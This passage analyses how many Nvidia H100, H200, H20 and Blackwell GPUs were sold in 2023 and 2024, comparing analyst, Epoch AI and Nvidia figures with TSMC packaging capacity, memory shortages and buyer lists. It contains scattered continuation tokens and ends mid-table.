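Omdia expected similar sales in the following quarters, and Tom's Hardware extrapolated that pace to 1.2 million H100s a year, not far above Epoch's total for H100s and H800s. The two figures are close partly by luck, because a constant 300,000 a quarter is far too high for the start of 2023 and too low for the end.

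### Omdia's third quarter and the largest buyers

Omdia counted nearly half a million A100s and H100s together in the third quarter, but the headline of the Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, leaves out the A100s. The difference matters because Epoch's figures for that quarter are 260,000 H100s and 400,000 chips of all four kinds. If Omdia used Nvidia's August-to-October quarter, the comparable Epoch figure is about 420,000, and the gap shrinks to less than a fifth.

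Omdia also expected more than 500,000 A100s and H100s in the fourth quarter, while Epoch estimates 466,000 of the four chips. Over the last three quarters of the year, Omdia's numbers total about 1.3 million and Epoch's total 1.14 million.

Omdia's and Epoch's revenue figures are nearly the same. TechPowerUp reports Omdia's estimate that Nvidia earned $34 billion from data-centre GPUs in 2023, and Epoch's counts multiplied by its central prices give $34.2 billion. Omdia therefore seems to have assumed a lower average price, and its higher counts are not evidence that Nvidia sold more GPUs than its revenue implies.

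Omdia estimated that the largest buyers were Microsoft and Meta, with up to 150,000 H100s each, followed by Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent, with 50,000 each. Tom's Hardware gives no period for these purchases, but they probably cover the year, because they add up to 500,000, as many as Omdia counted for the whole third quarter with A100s included. If so, these six companies bought about half of Epoch's million H100s and H800s. Omdia was probably counting H800s as H100s, since Tencent is Chinese and Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese buyers.

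Microsoft's figure of 150,000 H100s looks too low. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2024, in which one indirect customer accounted for about 19% of revenue, and suggests that this was most likely Microsoft. Nvidia must disclose any customer above 10%, and it disclosed no other indirect customer. Nineteen per cent of Nvidia's $60.9 billion revenue is $11.6 billion, while 150,000 H100s at $30,700 each would cost only $4.6 billion. Networking and other chips could account for some of the difference, but probably not all $7 billion.

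Meta's number passes the same test, because $4.6 billion is below the 10% threshold of $6.1 billion. Microsoft therefore probably bought many more Nvidia GPUs than Meta, unless the disclosure is wrong. It could be wrong, because Nvidia has to estimate its sales to companies that buy through intermediaries.

### TechInsights' 3.76 million

TechInsights counted a much broader group of products. Data Center Dynamics reports its figure as 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs in 2023, up 42% from 2022. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024) and eTeknix's *Nvidia Ships Nearly 4 Million Data-Center GPUs in 2023* both put the revenue from these GPUs at $36.2 billion, or about $9,600 each. Dividing Nvidia's reported computing revenue of $38.95 billion for fiscal 2024 by the same count gives a little over $10,000. Both averages are a third of an H100's price or less,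 so most of the 3.76 million must have been cheaper chips.

Nvidia had evidently already been selling large numbers of inexpensive data-centre cards before the H100 arrived. TechInsights puts its 2022 shipments at 2.64 million GPUs and the revenue from them at $10.9 billion, or about $4,100 each, when even an A100 cost at least $10,000. Tom's Hardware mentions one inexpensive card, the A30, which companies used for inference and technical computing. Nvidia announced another, the L40S, in the summer of 2023.

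Other broad counts have the same problem. TrendForce (2023) projected shipments of about 1.18 million AI servers that year. If each had held eight H100s, the industry would have needed 9.4 million of them.

The number of H100-class chips hidden in TechInsights' total depends on what the cheaper cards cost. Suppose that H100s and H800s sold for $30,000 on average, and that Epoch is right about the 286,000 A100s and A800s and their price of about $12,200. The count and revenue from TechInsights then give:

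| Average price of the remaining GPUs | H100s and H800s in 2023 |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.01 million |
| $2,000 | 0.92 million |
| $3,000 | 0.83 million |
| $5,000 | 0.61 million |

The TechInsights and Epoch estimates are therefore consistent only if the other cards were very cheap. Epoch's four chips account for $34.2 billion of the $36.2 billion, which leaves $2 billion for almost 2.5 million other GPUs, or about $800 each. That price is implausibly low for data-centre hardware. Either TechInsights counted too many cards, or Epoch's H100 estimate is somewhat too high because it includes revenue from cheaper products.

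TechInsights' numbers also have problems. According to Wallstreetcn, the firm put AMD's shipments at about 500,000 and Intel's at 400,000, but its total for Nvidia, AMD and Intel is only 90,000 above Nvidia's alone. Shipments of 50,000 and 40,000 would fit exactly, so someone probably added a zero to each. TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024) also values the 2023 market at $17.7 billion and gives Nvidia 65% of it, or $11.5 billion. That is less than a third of the revenue in the GPU study, so the firm must have defined the market very differently.

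### About a million

Adding Epoch's intervals for the H100 and H800 gives 840,000 to 1.2 million chips, with a central estimate of 1.01 million. Accounting for cheaper cards would extend the lower end, because moving the $2 billion to $3 billion in forecast L40 sales out of the H100 column removes 65,000 to 100,000 chips.

If Nvidia received a lower average price of $24,000 per chip, Epoch's revenue figure for the H100 and H800 would imply shipments of about 1.28 million. An average that low seems unlikely in a year of shortage, and any L40 revenue included in Epoch's figure would reduce the chip count.

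These figures are for chips sold. The number packaged in 2023 was probably higher, because chips are packaged weeks before they are sold and Epoch's quarterly count rose again in early 2024, to about 551,000. The evidence suggests that Nvidia sold about 800,000 to 1.2 million H100-class GPUs in 2023, most likely close to a million, and that nearly nine in ten of them were H100s.

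## What limited production, and how many chips could the packaging lines build?

Factory capacity is another way to estimate how many H100s Nvidia made. Every H100 passes through TSMC's CoWoS lines, which join the processor to its memory, and in 2023 those lines could not keep up with orders. The number of wafers the lines could process and Nvidia's share of them give a rough estimate of how many chips Nvidia could have made, with no need for price data.

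### Why packaging ran short

TSMC had room to make more processors in 2023, when most of its other business was weak and it expected revenue to fall by about 10%. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held in July, chief executive C. C. Wei said the company had no problem producing the processors for AI chips, but packaging capacity, particularly for CoWoS, was "very tight". He expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024.

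In September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei Asia that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction* (2023) reports that he said TSMC could meet about 80% of customers' needs and expected new lines to relieve the shortage in a year and a half. A month earlier, JPMorgan had estimated shortages of 20% to 30%, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023). Both figures compare output with what customers asked for. Buyers tend to order more than they need when a product is scarce, so the true gap may have been smaller.

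New lines took time because packaging tools arrived three to six months after TSMC ordered them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024) reports that TSMC resumed buying CoWoS equipment only in April 2023 and bought more in June and October.

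TSMC had also underestimated the boom. In July 2023, AI processors for servers brought in about 6% of its revenue, and it forecast that rapid growth would raise their share to the low teens in five years. In October 2024, TSMC (2024) expected the share to reach the mid-teens in 2024.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was also scarce, though it is harder to tell how much this limited production. In August 2023, JPMorgan described CoWoS as the key bottleneck and HBM as also in short supply. By May 2024, industry sources quoted in TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) considered memory a bottleneck too. Each new generation of HBM was harder to make because it stacked more memory dies and needed more layers of extreme ultraviolet lithography.

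The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide HBM sales tripled during 2024, from $2.5 billion in the first quarter to $7.5 billion in the fourth. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 64% to 68% of the memory, so there appears to have been some to spare.

Much of the remainder was probably of little use to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American export controls on HBM took effect. By stack count, that is enough for 1.4 million H100s. But Epoch assumes that most were HBM2e, an older type, while the H100 uses HBM3 and the H200 uses HBM3e. Nvidia could therefore have been short of HBM3 and HBM3e even though older memory was plentiful.

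### Counting chips from packaging wafers

A CoWoS wafer is a silicon disc, 300 mm across, that TSMC divides into interposers, one for each package. The number of chips a customer can get from the lines is:

chips packaged = wafers a month × months × the customer's share × packages per wafer × yield

Yield is the fraction of packages that work. Epoch puts it at 95% to 99% for the type of CoWoS that Hopper chips use, so it adds little uncertainty compared with the other inputs.

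**Wafers.** TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes put it at 8,000 wafers a month in June 2023. Epoch uses analysts' figures of 13,000 to 16,000 a month for the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 for the end of 2024. If capacity was flat at 8,000 until the end of June 2023 and then rose steadily to the midpoint of each year-end range, TSMC could have processed about 115,500 wafers in 2023 and 312,000 in 2024.

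JPMorgan estimated that Nvidia would account for 60% of CoWoS demand in 2023, and TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023) put Nvidia's share of capacity at almost 60% that November. DigiTimes expected Nvidia to use about half of the capacity available at the end of 2024. A range of 40% to 60% covers these estimates and allows for a somewhat lower share.

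Published values for the number of packages per wafer differ by a factor of three. Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, by the researcher Alex de Vries, uses nine H100s per wafer, a number from the Korean trade publication TheElec. That seems too low given the chip's size. An H100's processor and its six memory positions, each about 11 by 11 mm, need an interposer of roughly 48 by 33 mm even with no gaps between the pieces. Nine interposers of that size would cover only a fifth of the wafer. About 30 would fit, or 28 if each were 2 mm longer and wider to leave gaps.

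JPMorgan's forecast that TSMC would produce 1.8 to 1.9 million H100s in 2023 implies a similar number of chips per wafer. If capacity had reached 11,000 wafers a month by December, as DigiTimes forecast, Nvidia's 60% share would have been about 63,000 wafers for the year, which works out to about 29 chips per wafer. The calculation below uses 28, with a yield of 97%.

For 2023, with half of TSMC's capacity, Nvidia gets:

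115,500 wafers × 50% × 28 × 97% = 1.57 million chips

The calculation for 2024 needs an extra step, because Blackwell packages are larger. De Vries cites forecasts that Nvidia would make about 450,000 Blackwell chips in the last quarter from about 32,000 wafers, or 14 per wafer. Setting those wafers aside first, and using the rest for Hopper chips, gives:

| Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity | Chips packaged in 2023 | Chips packaged in 2024 |
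|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 million | 2.97 million |
| 50% | 1.57 million | 3.82 million |
| 60% | 1.88 million | 4.67 million |

These are totals for every Nvidia chip that uses CoWoS, including the A100 and the H20, so they should not be read as counts of H100s. (An A100 package is almost the same size as an H100's, so both fit the same calculation.)

### Comparison with the revenue-based totals

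Epoch's sales table lists 1.29 million A100s, A800s, H100s and H800s for 2023. Adjusting for the lag between packaging and sale raises the estimate of chips packaged that year to about 1.56 million. The packaging lines could have built almost exactly that many for Nvidia if it had half of their capacity.

For 2024, the same adjustment gives about 2.5 million H100s and H200s. Nvidia also packaged roughly 1.5 million H20s, including about 300,000 that US export controls later stopped it from selling. Adding the 450,000 Blackwell chips brings the total to about 4.5 million, which would have required a share of about 58%.

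Both shares are plausible, so the two methods agree. But the test is weak, because the range of 40% to 60% allows the 2023 total to be a fifth higher or lower than the central result. A revenue-based estimate with an error that large would also have passed.

Packaging capacity helps rule out extreme numbers. TechInsights counted 3.76 million data-centre GPUs for 2023, but they cannot all have been A100- or H100-type chips, because all of TSMC's CoWoS lines together could have built only about 3.1 million packages that year. If Nvidia had 60% of that capacity, at least half of the GPUs in the count must have been cards that do not use CoWoS.

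The *Financial Times* forecast of 550,000 H100s looks too low by the same reasoning. That many chips would have taken about 20,000 wafers. If Nvidia had half the capacity, it would have had enough left for another million packages, but Epoch estimates that it sold only 286,000 A100s and A800s. H800s and chips awaiting sale could account for part of the difference, though probably not most of it.

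The method also assumes that the lines ran full, so it may overestimate production early in 2023, before the rush of AI orders. It may underestimate later production because it leaves out packaging by other companies. The American firm Amkor began to supply some in late 2023, and SPIL, a Taiwanese packager, was due to follow in early 2024. JPMorgan thought these suppliers might concentrate on older chips like the A100, because they could find it difficult to increase production of the H100.

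### How the capacity forecasts rose

An analyst using this method in mid-2023 would have got a much lower estimate for 2024, because almost everyone expected TSMC to build fewer packaging lines than it did.

| Date of forecast | Wafers a month by the end of 2024 | Forecaster or outlet | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | About 20,000 | DigiTimes | Tom's Hardware |
| July 2023 | Up to 16,600 | Press report | Greenpeace |
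| August 2023 | 28,000–30,000 | JPMorgan | TrendForce |
| November 2023 | 35,000 | UDN News | TrendForce |
| March 2024 | Possibly over 40,000 | MoneyDJ | TrendForce |
| May 2024 | Nearly 40,000 | TrendForce | TrendForce |
| October 2024 | More than 40,000 | TechPowerUp | TechPowerUp |

DigiTimes' forecast of 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 was too low by almost half compared with the later benchmark of 35,000 to 40,000. The forecasts from November 2023 onwards were close, though the highest were slightly too high. If TSMC had gone from 11,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 20,000 a year later, as DigiTimes forecast, it would have processed about 186,000 wafers in 2024, 40% fewer than the 312,000 calculated above.

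Early forecasters could not account for equipment that TSMC had not yet ordered. Orders for tools that arrive within six months are a poor guide to capacity eighteen months away, and TSMC placed several more rounds of orders after June 2023, including one in March 2024 for delivery in the fourth quarter. TSMC was also cautious in public. In July 2023, Wei declined to give analysts an exact figure and spoke of roughly doubling capacity, which the company later clarified meant from 2023 to 2024.

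Estimates of capacity at the end of 2023 also rose. UDN's 35,000 wafers a month was 120% more than a year earlier, which implies a little under 16,000 at the end of 2023. Five months earlier, DigiTimes had expected 11,000 by that date. A forecast that correctly predicted the doubling but started from 11,000 would have reached only 22,000.

### From packaging capacity to electricity

De Vries, who now publishes as de Vries-Gao, used the packaging bottleneck to estimate AI's electricity consumption. *Artificial intelligence: Supply chain constraints and energy implications* (*Joule*, 2025) infers the number of accelerators from CoWoS capacity, then estimates how much power systems built from them would draw.

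The Greenpeace appendix includes a similar chip count. It multiplies the highest reported year-end monthly capacity by twelve, which gives 156,000 wafers for 2023 and 480,000 for 2024. De Vries deliberately chose high values to find the limits of the industry's environmental impact. But capacity was rising throughout both years, so these totals are about 35% and 54% higher than those calculated above, which assume a gradual rise.

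Assuming nine chips per wafer lowers the result. The appendix gives a maximum of 1.39 million H100-sized packages in 2023 across all of TSMC's customers, less than half of the 3.1 million that 28 chips per wafer would allow.

The split between chip models depends on other people's estimates. For 2023, de Vries assumes 600,000 H100s, the average of the *Financial Times* forecast and a figure of 650,000 from Omdia. After setting aside 10% of capacity for Broadcom, which helps to make Google's chips, the appendix assigns everything left over to the A100:

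| Chip | Year | Estimated production | How the appendix gets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2023 | 600,000 | Average of press forecasts |
| Nvidia A100 | 2023 | 651,000 | Remaining capacity |
| Nvidia H100 | 2024 | 1,750,000 | Middle of a reported plan |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1,314,000 | Remaining capacity |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 450,000 | Analysts' forecast |
| AMD MI300X | 2024 | 500,000 | Industry estimate |

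Any error in the capacity, the number of chips per wafer or the H100 forecast ends up in the A100 and H200 rows. The A100 figure, for example, is more than twice Epoch's estimate of A100 and A800 sales. Nvidia's 2023 total of 1.25 million is close to Epoch's 1.29 million mostly because the high wafer count and the low number of chips per wafer cancel out.

*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) summarises the *Joule* study's main results: AI systems had a power demand of 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024, about 20% of all data-centre demand, and could reach 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. For comparison, the United Kingdom's average electricity demand in 2023 was 30.7 gigawatts.

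The International Energy Agency (IEA) provides a useful check because it started from commercial data on equipment shipments. It estimated that AI accounted for 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024. Data centres used 47.4 gigawatts on average that year, so AI used about 7.1 gigawatts. The 9.4-gigawatt figure is for the end of the year, when far more chips were running, so a gap of about this size is to be expected.

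The 23 gigawatts is less certain because it depended on how many chips the industry would make and install in 2025. Even the 2024 estimate needs assumptions about how hard operators run their chips and how much power cooling and other equipment add. Companies provide little data to check these assumptions against. De Vries-Gao found that none of eleven large technology companies reported the electricity it used for AI. Dux's *Measuring AI’s power appetite ‘bottom-up’* quotes the study's conclusion, which presents the study as "a starting point for further investigation in an otherwise opaque industry".

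Chips are installed some time after they are packaged, so a study that treats a year's packaging capacity as equipment running at the end of that year will also overstate demand. The error is larger when production is growing faster.

### When the limit moved

Epoch's data on chip components, released in May 2026, cover the American designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and show how the shortage developed from the start of 2024. In 2024, Nvidia used 53.4% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity but only 5.4% of the most advanced processor wafers.

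Packaging was the harder limit partly because AI chips already took most of the CoWoS lines, which left few other customers to outbid. Phones and PCs use most of the advanced processor wafers, so Nvidia could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out. The price of packaging was hardly an obstacle, since at Epoch's $12,000 per wafer, packaging an H100 costs about $440, less than 2% of what Nvidia earned from selling one.

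Epoch estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83% in the second quarter as TSMC opened more lines, and stayed near that level for the rest of the year. Liu's September 2023 forecast of an 18-month shortage was therefore about right, while Wei's expectation of relief by late 2024 was slightly too optimistic.

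The quarterly shares are less precise than they look because Epoch assumes that capacity grew smoothly between year-ends and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before a sale. A small change in either assumption could move chips from one quarter to the next, and Epoch calls its estimate for the first quarter of 2025 fragile for this reason.

A lower share also doesn't necessarily mean that lines stood idle. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, AMD and Google used about 82% of the capacity in 2024, yet TechPowerUp reports that TSMC still could not meet demand that October. Epoch does not track every customer, and new lines may have taken time to reach their rated output.

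Epoch's figure for Nvidia's packaging in 2024 is 187,000 wafers, close to JPMorgan's 192,000. It also matches the 60% row in the table above, although it is 53.4% of Epoch's higher figure for total capacity, about 350,000 wafers. Epoch calculated the wafers from its own sales estimates, so the match does not independently confirm the number of chips sold. JPMorgan's number is better evidence, but the bank has not published its method.

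As the packaging shortage eased in 2025, memory became the main constraint. The four designers' share of HBM rose to 97% by the last quarter of the year. Nvidia's newer chips needed much more of it than the H100, which carries 80 GB. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, carries 288 GB. Memory rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

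By March 2026, processor wafers had become scarce as well. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers as one of the biggest limits on AI chips, if not the biggest, with memory next and packaging "tight but easing". Most new accelerators were moving to the 3-nanometre process at once, and TSMC lacked the cleanroom space to add capacity quickly. Two months later, Epoch put more weight on memory and expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

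Multiplying CoWoS packaging capacity by chips per wafer works well for estimating production in 2023 and 2024, because CoWoS was the scarcest input for much of that time and output stayed close to capacity. From the middle of 2025, the lines could package more chips than the designers had memory or processors for, so the same calculation gives only an upper limit, and actual production could be well below it.

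## Did Nvidia meet its plan for 2024, and who got the chips?

Nvidia very probably beat its plan for 2024. In August 2023, while chip packaging was still scarce, the *Financial Times* reported that the company meant to make 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 2.67 million H100s and H200s, a third more than the top of that range. Nvidia also sold almost a million H20s, the cut-down chip for China, and about 200,000 of the new B200s. Roughly half of the H100s and H200s went to four American cloud companies.

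### Sales against the plan

Epoch's table of January 2026 gives these figures, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Quarter of 2024 | H100 and H200 | H20 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 551,000 (467,000–647,000) | 139,000 (107,000–182,000) | None |
| Second | 649,000 (552,000–762,000) | 224,000 (173,000–290,000) | None |
| Third | 791,000 (676,000–930,000) | 274,000 (212,000–354,000) | None |
| Fourth | 681,000 (580,000–797,000) | 325,000 (251,000–424,000) | 201,000 (172,000–235,000) |
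| Year | 2,672,000 (2,275,000–3,136,000) | 963,000 (743,000–1,251,000) | 201,000 (172,000–235,000) |
| Year, in H100-equivalents | 2,672,000 | 144,000 | 508,000 |

The year's intervals are again sums of the quarterly ones, and even the low end for the H100 and H200 is above 2 million. Nvidia would have had to earn about $38,000 per chip for sales to stay within the plan, but by September 2024 SemiAnalysis was reporting prices of $20,000 to $23,000.

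Huang's lifetime count of 4 million Hopper GPUs is lower than Epoch's 4.3 million. If the whole difference were in 2024 sales, Nvidia would still have sold about 2.4 million H100s and H200s that year. For 2024 sales to have been only 2 million, the lifetime total would have to be about 3.6 million, and Huang would have had to round it up to 4 million.

The plan was about right on growth. The *Financial Times* report, which The Asia Business Daily's *Will Nvidia Rise Further Next Year* dates to 23 August, put 2023 output at 550,000, which implied that 2024 output would be 2.7 to 3.6 times as high. Epoch's totals imply that it was 3.0 times as high. The newspaper's sources seem to have estimated Nvidia's growth well but underestimated its 2023 output.

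It is reasonable to count the H200 towards the plan, because Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024* describes the plan in terms of the GH100, the processor inside both the H100 and the H200. Counting H20s as well would raise the total to 3.6 million, but Nvidia launched the H20 only after American export rules changed in October 2023, so a plan from August could hardly have included it.

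### A million H20s

Many reports count "Hopper GPUs", which include the H20 as well as the H100 and H200. Epoch estimates that H20s made up more than a quarter of the Hopper GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024 but only 5% of their computing power. The 963,000 H20s had the computing power of about 144,000 H100s, so treating every Hopper GPU as an H100 would overstate the computing power of that year's Hopper sales by 29%.

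Epoch's count is close to the roughly one million H20s, worth more than $12 billion, that Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* attributes to unnamed analysts. This match gives the count only limited support. TechNode's *Nvidia may earn 12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024) reported the same two numbers in July 2024 as a SemiAnalysis forecast, so the analysts may have been repeating a mid-year prediction. Epoch also used the Reuters figures to choose its price range for the H20, though its count is partly independent of them because it starts from China's share of Nvidia's revenue.

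The $12 billion from the H20 was about a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2025, which was $115.3 billion. Fortune (2025) compared it with annual revenue of $60.9 billion, which would make the H20 a fifth of Nvidia's business, but that revenue was for fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024, before the H20 went on sale.

H20 sales grew throughout 2024 and rose again in early 2025, when Chinese companies wanted chips to run DeepSeek's models. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025. According to Reuters' *Nvidia orders 300000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*, Nvidia then warned that it would write off $5.5 billion of inventory, and Huang said it was giving up $15 billion in potential sales. At Epoch's 2025 price, $15 billion would have bought about 1.3 million H20s. Together, they would have had the raw computing power of about 200,000 H100s, but would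 have matched considerably more H100s for inference.

### The H200 and the first Blackwell chips

The H200 went on sale in 2024, and one analyst cited by Epoch AI predicted that it would account for most Hopper sales from the middle of the year. If it made up just over half of H100 and H200 sales in the second half, Nvidia sold about 740,000 H200s that year, or 28% of the two chips' total. De Vries-Gao's figure of 1.3 million H200s seems too high, because it would leave few H100s in the second half.

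Blackwell arrived late. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech* mentions a production error that delayed deliveries, followed by reports of overheating. Heating problems in the 72-chip racks led cloud companies to cancel or delay some orders, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia still reported $11.0 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025. At roughly $37,000 each, that is about 300,000 chips. Epoch's usual conversion assigns two-thirds of them to calendar 2024. That is probably too many, because the chip had only just gone on sale and sales were rising steeply, to an estimated 521,000 B200s in the next calendar quarter, according to Epoch. If Nvidia shipped half of the 300,000 in January, the 2024 total would be about 150,000 chips, or 380,000 H100-equivalents instead of 508,000. Either way, the B200s sold at the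 end of the year added much more computing power than a full year of H20 sales.

H100 and H200 sales fell by 14% in the fourth quarter, when Blackwell began using some of the same packaging capacity. Each wafer holds 14 Blackwell or 28 Hopper packages, so the 201,000 B200s used enough capacity for about 400,000 Hopper chips.

The delay therefore probably raised Hopper output in 2024, because TSMC could use some of the spare capacity for H100s and H200s. It is hard to know by how much, since the two generations use different versions of CoWoS and TSMC may not have been able to switch its lines freely. The delay would have reduced total computing power, though by a smaller amount, because a wafer of Blackwell chips has the computing power of about 35 H100s, compared with 28 for a wafer of Hopper chips.

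### Omdia's list of buyers

In December 2024 the *Financial Times* published Omdia's estimates of who bought Hopper GPUs that year. According to the NZ Herald's reprint of the article, Omdia used companies' reported capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain information. The number for xAI and Tesla comes from Data Center Dynamics, and the one for Oracle comes from Epoch AI.

| Buyer | Hopper GPUs bought in 2024 | H100-equivalents |
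|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | About 230,000 | 34,000 if all were H20s |
| Tencent | About 230,000 | 34,000 if all were H20s |
| Meta | 224,000 | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | About 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 125,000 |

Microsoft bought more than three times as many Hopper chips in 2024 as in 2023, which fits Omdia's earlier figure of up to 150,000 for 2023. Confino (2024), in *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*, ranks Tencent and ByteDance as Nvidia's next largest customers, ahead of Meta. They did buy more chips than Meta, but if they bought only H20s, Meta received more than six times as much computing power as either. Omdia's published figures include H20s but don't count them separately, so the total for each of the two Chinese companies is between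 34,000 and 230,000 H100-equivalents, and probably close to the bottom of that range.

The Chinese figures also fit poorly with a total of a million H20s. Heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek* points out that Omdia's figures for Chinese buyers came to fewer than half a million chips. Alibaba and smaller companies also bought H20s, but they would have had to buy more than half of the million to make up the difference. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Omdia published its numbers before the year was over and Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold only 637,000 H20s by the end of September.

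The eight entries in the table add up to 1.86 million chips. A forum post, *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, gives Omdia's total for Nvidia's 12 largest customers as over 2 million. Epoch's comparable figure for all customers, including those who bought H20s, is 3.63 million. Either smaller buyers took well over a million chips or Omdia's counts are too low.

### Nvidia's figure for the cloud companies

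Nvidia later gave a number that makes the second explanation more likely, at least for the cloud companies. A slide from its March 2025 developer conference (Nvidia, 2025) gives a 2024 total of 1.3 million Hopper GPUs for the top four American cloud providers. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) names the four as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Omdia's numbers for the same companies add up to 975,000, a quarter less.

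Omdia may have counted only part of the year, as Epoch AI suggests. Epoch's quarterly figures imply that Nvidia had made 75% of its 2024 sales of H100s and H200s by the end of September, and 975,000 is 75% of 1.3 million. But Omdia's spending estimates seem to cover the full year. Omdia put worldwide spending on servers in 2024 at $229 billion and Nvidia's share at 43%, or about $98 billion, slightly less than Nvidia's compute revenue of $102.2 billion for fiscal 2025. Omdia may instead have assigned some of the cloud companies' chips to other buyers, or assumed that Nvidia charged more per chip.

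Revenue shares give another estimate. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Epoch combined their figures with Omdia's and concluded that Microsoft brought in about 21% of data-centre revenue, Amazon and Google 8% each, and Oracle roughly 5%. Applied to Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2025, excluding Blackwell and software, their combined 42% share would buy about 1.3 million chips at Epoch's central price, the same number as on Nvidia's slide. Microsoft's part would be about 660,000, well above Omdia's 485,000. The match with Nvidia's slide is partly luck, because the shares are rounded and large cloud companies pay less than other customers.

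Nvidia's slide can also test Epoch's total for the year. Nvidia said that cloud providers brought in about 45% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2024, and large ones about 50% in the quarter that ended in January 2025. If they bought the same share of H100s and H200s, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million. That calculation needs two corrections:

- American cloud companies do not buy H20s. Leaving out $12 billion of H20 revenue raises their share of the rest to about 53%, which lowers the total to 2.45 million.
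- They pay perhaps 5% to 10% less per server than smaller cloud companies. Epoch calculates that they therefore get 3% to 6% more chips for their money than their share of revenue implies, which lowers the total to between 2.3 and 2.4 million.

With the analysts' lower share of 42%, the same corrections give 2.6 to 2.7 million. Epoch's estimate of 2.67 million is at the upper end of these results, so it may be somewhat too high, but every result is above the 2 million in Nvidia's plan.

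The 1.3 million figure is rounded and may count orders rather than deliveries. The slide shows it beside 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs for early 2025, which Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025) describes as orders. The Blackwell number counts processor dies, as Huang's later count does, so it equals 1.8 million packages. That is 1.4 times the Hopper figure, not 2.8 times as the slide seems to show.

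### The remaining buyers

Huang told analysts that the Blackwell orders left out Meta, smaller cloud companies and startups, and the Hopper figure apparently leaves them out too. Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year. Omdia estimates that it bought a third fewer. Meta never confirmed whether it met its goal, and it may have bought fewer because it also became a large customer of AMD.

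The numbers for CoreWeave are better, because the company had to publish them when it filed to go public. It had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later, so it added 197,000. Its data centres' power capacity grew by 290 megawatts that year, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. Epoch AI calculates from server specifications that an H100 or H200 needs about 1,454 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. The close match suggests that nearly all of the new chips were H100s and H200s.

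Putting the best figure for each buyer together gives a rough division of Epoch's 2.67 million:

| Buyer | H100s and H200s in 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle | 1.3 million | Nvidia's statement |
| Meta | 224,000–340,000 | Omdia's estimate and Meta's plan |
| xAI and Tesla | About 200,000 | Omdia's estimate |
| CoreWeave | 197,000 | Company filing |
| All others | 630,000–750,000 | Remainder |

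The last row covers smaller cloud companies, governments, universities and ordinary businesses. It is the total minus the rows above, so it includes any errors in those figures. If Nvidia sold only 2.4 million H100s and H200s, the last row falls to between 360,000 and 480,000.

### Who owned the chips

Companies also use chips they bought in earlier years. You and Owen (2024), in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, estimated for Epoch how many AI chips each of four companies owned by the middle of 2024. They took Nvidia's revenue from AI chips since early 2022, about $90 billion, and treated every chip sold in 2022 as an A100 and every later one as an H100. This gave a total of roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which they divided among customers according to each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch's more detailed table of January 2026 gives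 about 2.9 million for the same period. The two estimates are expected to agree because they use the same revenue.

Voronoi, which published a chart of the results, gives the totals for each company. They can be compared with Omdia's figures for 2023 and 2024 combined:

| Company | You and Owen: Nvidia chips owned by mid-2024, in H100-equivalents | Omdia: Hopper GPUs bought in 2023 and 2024 |
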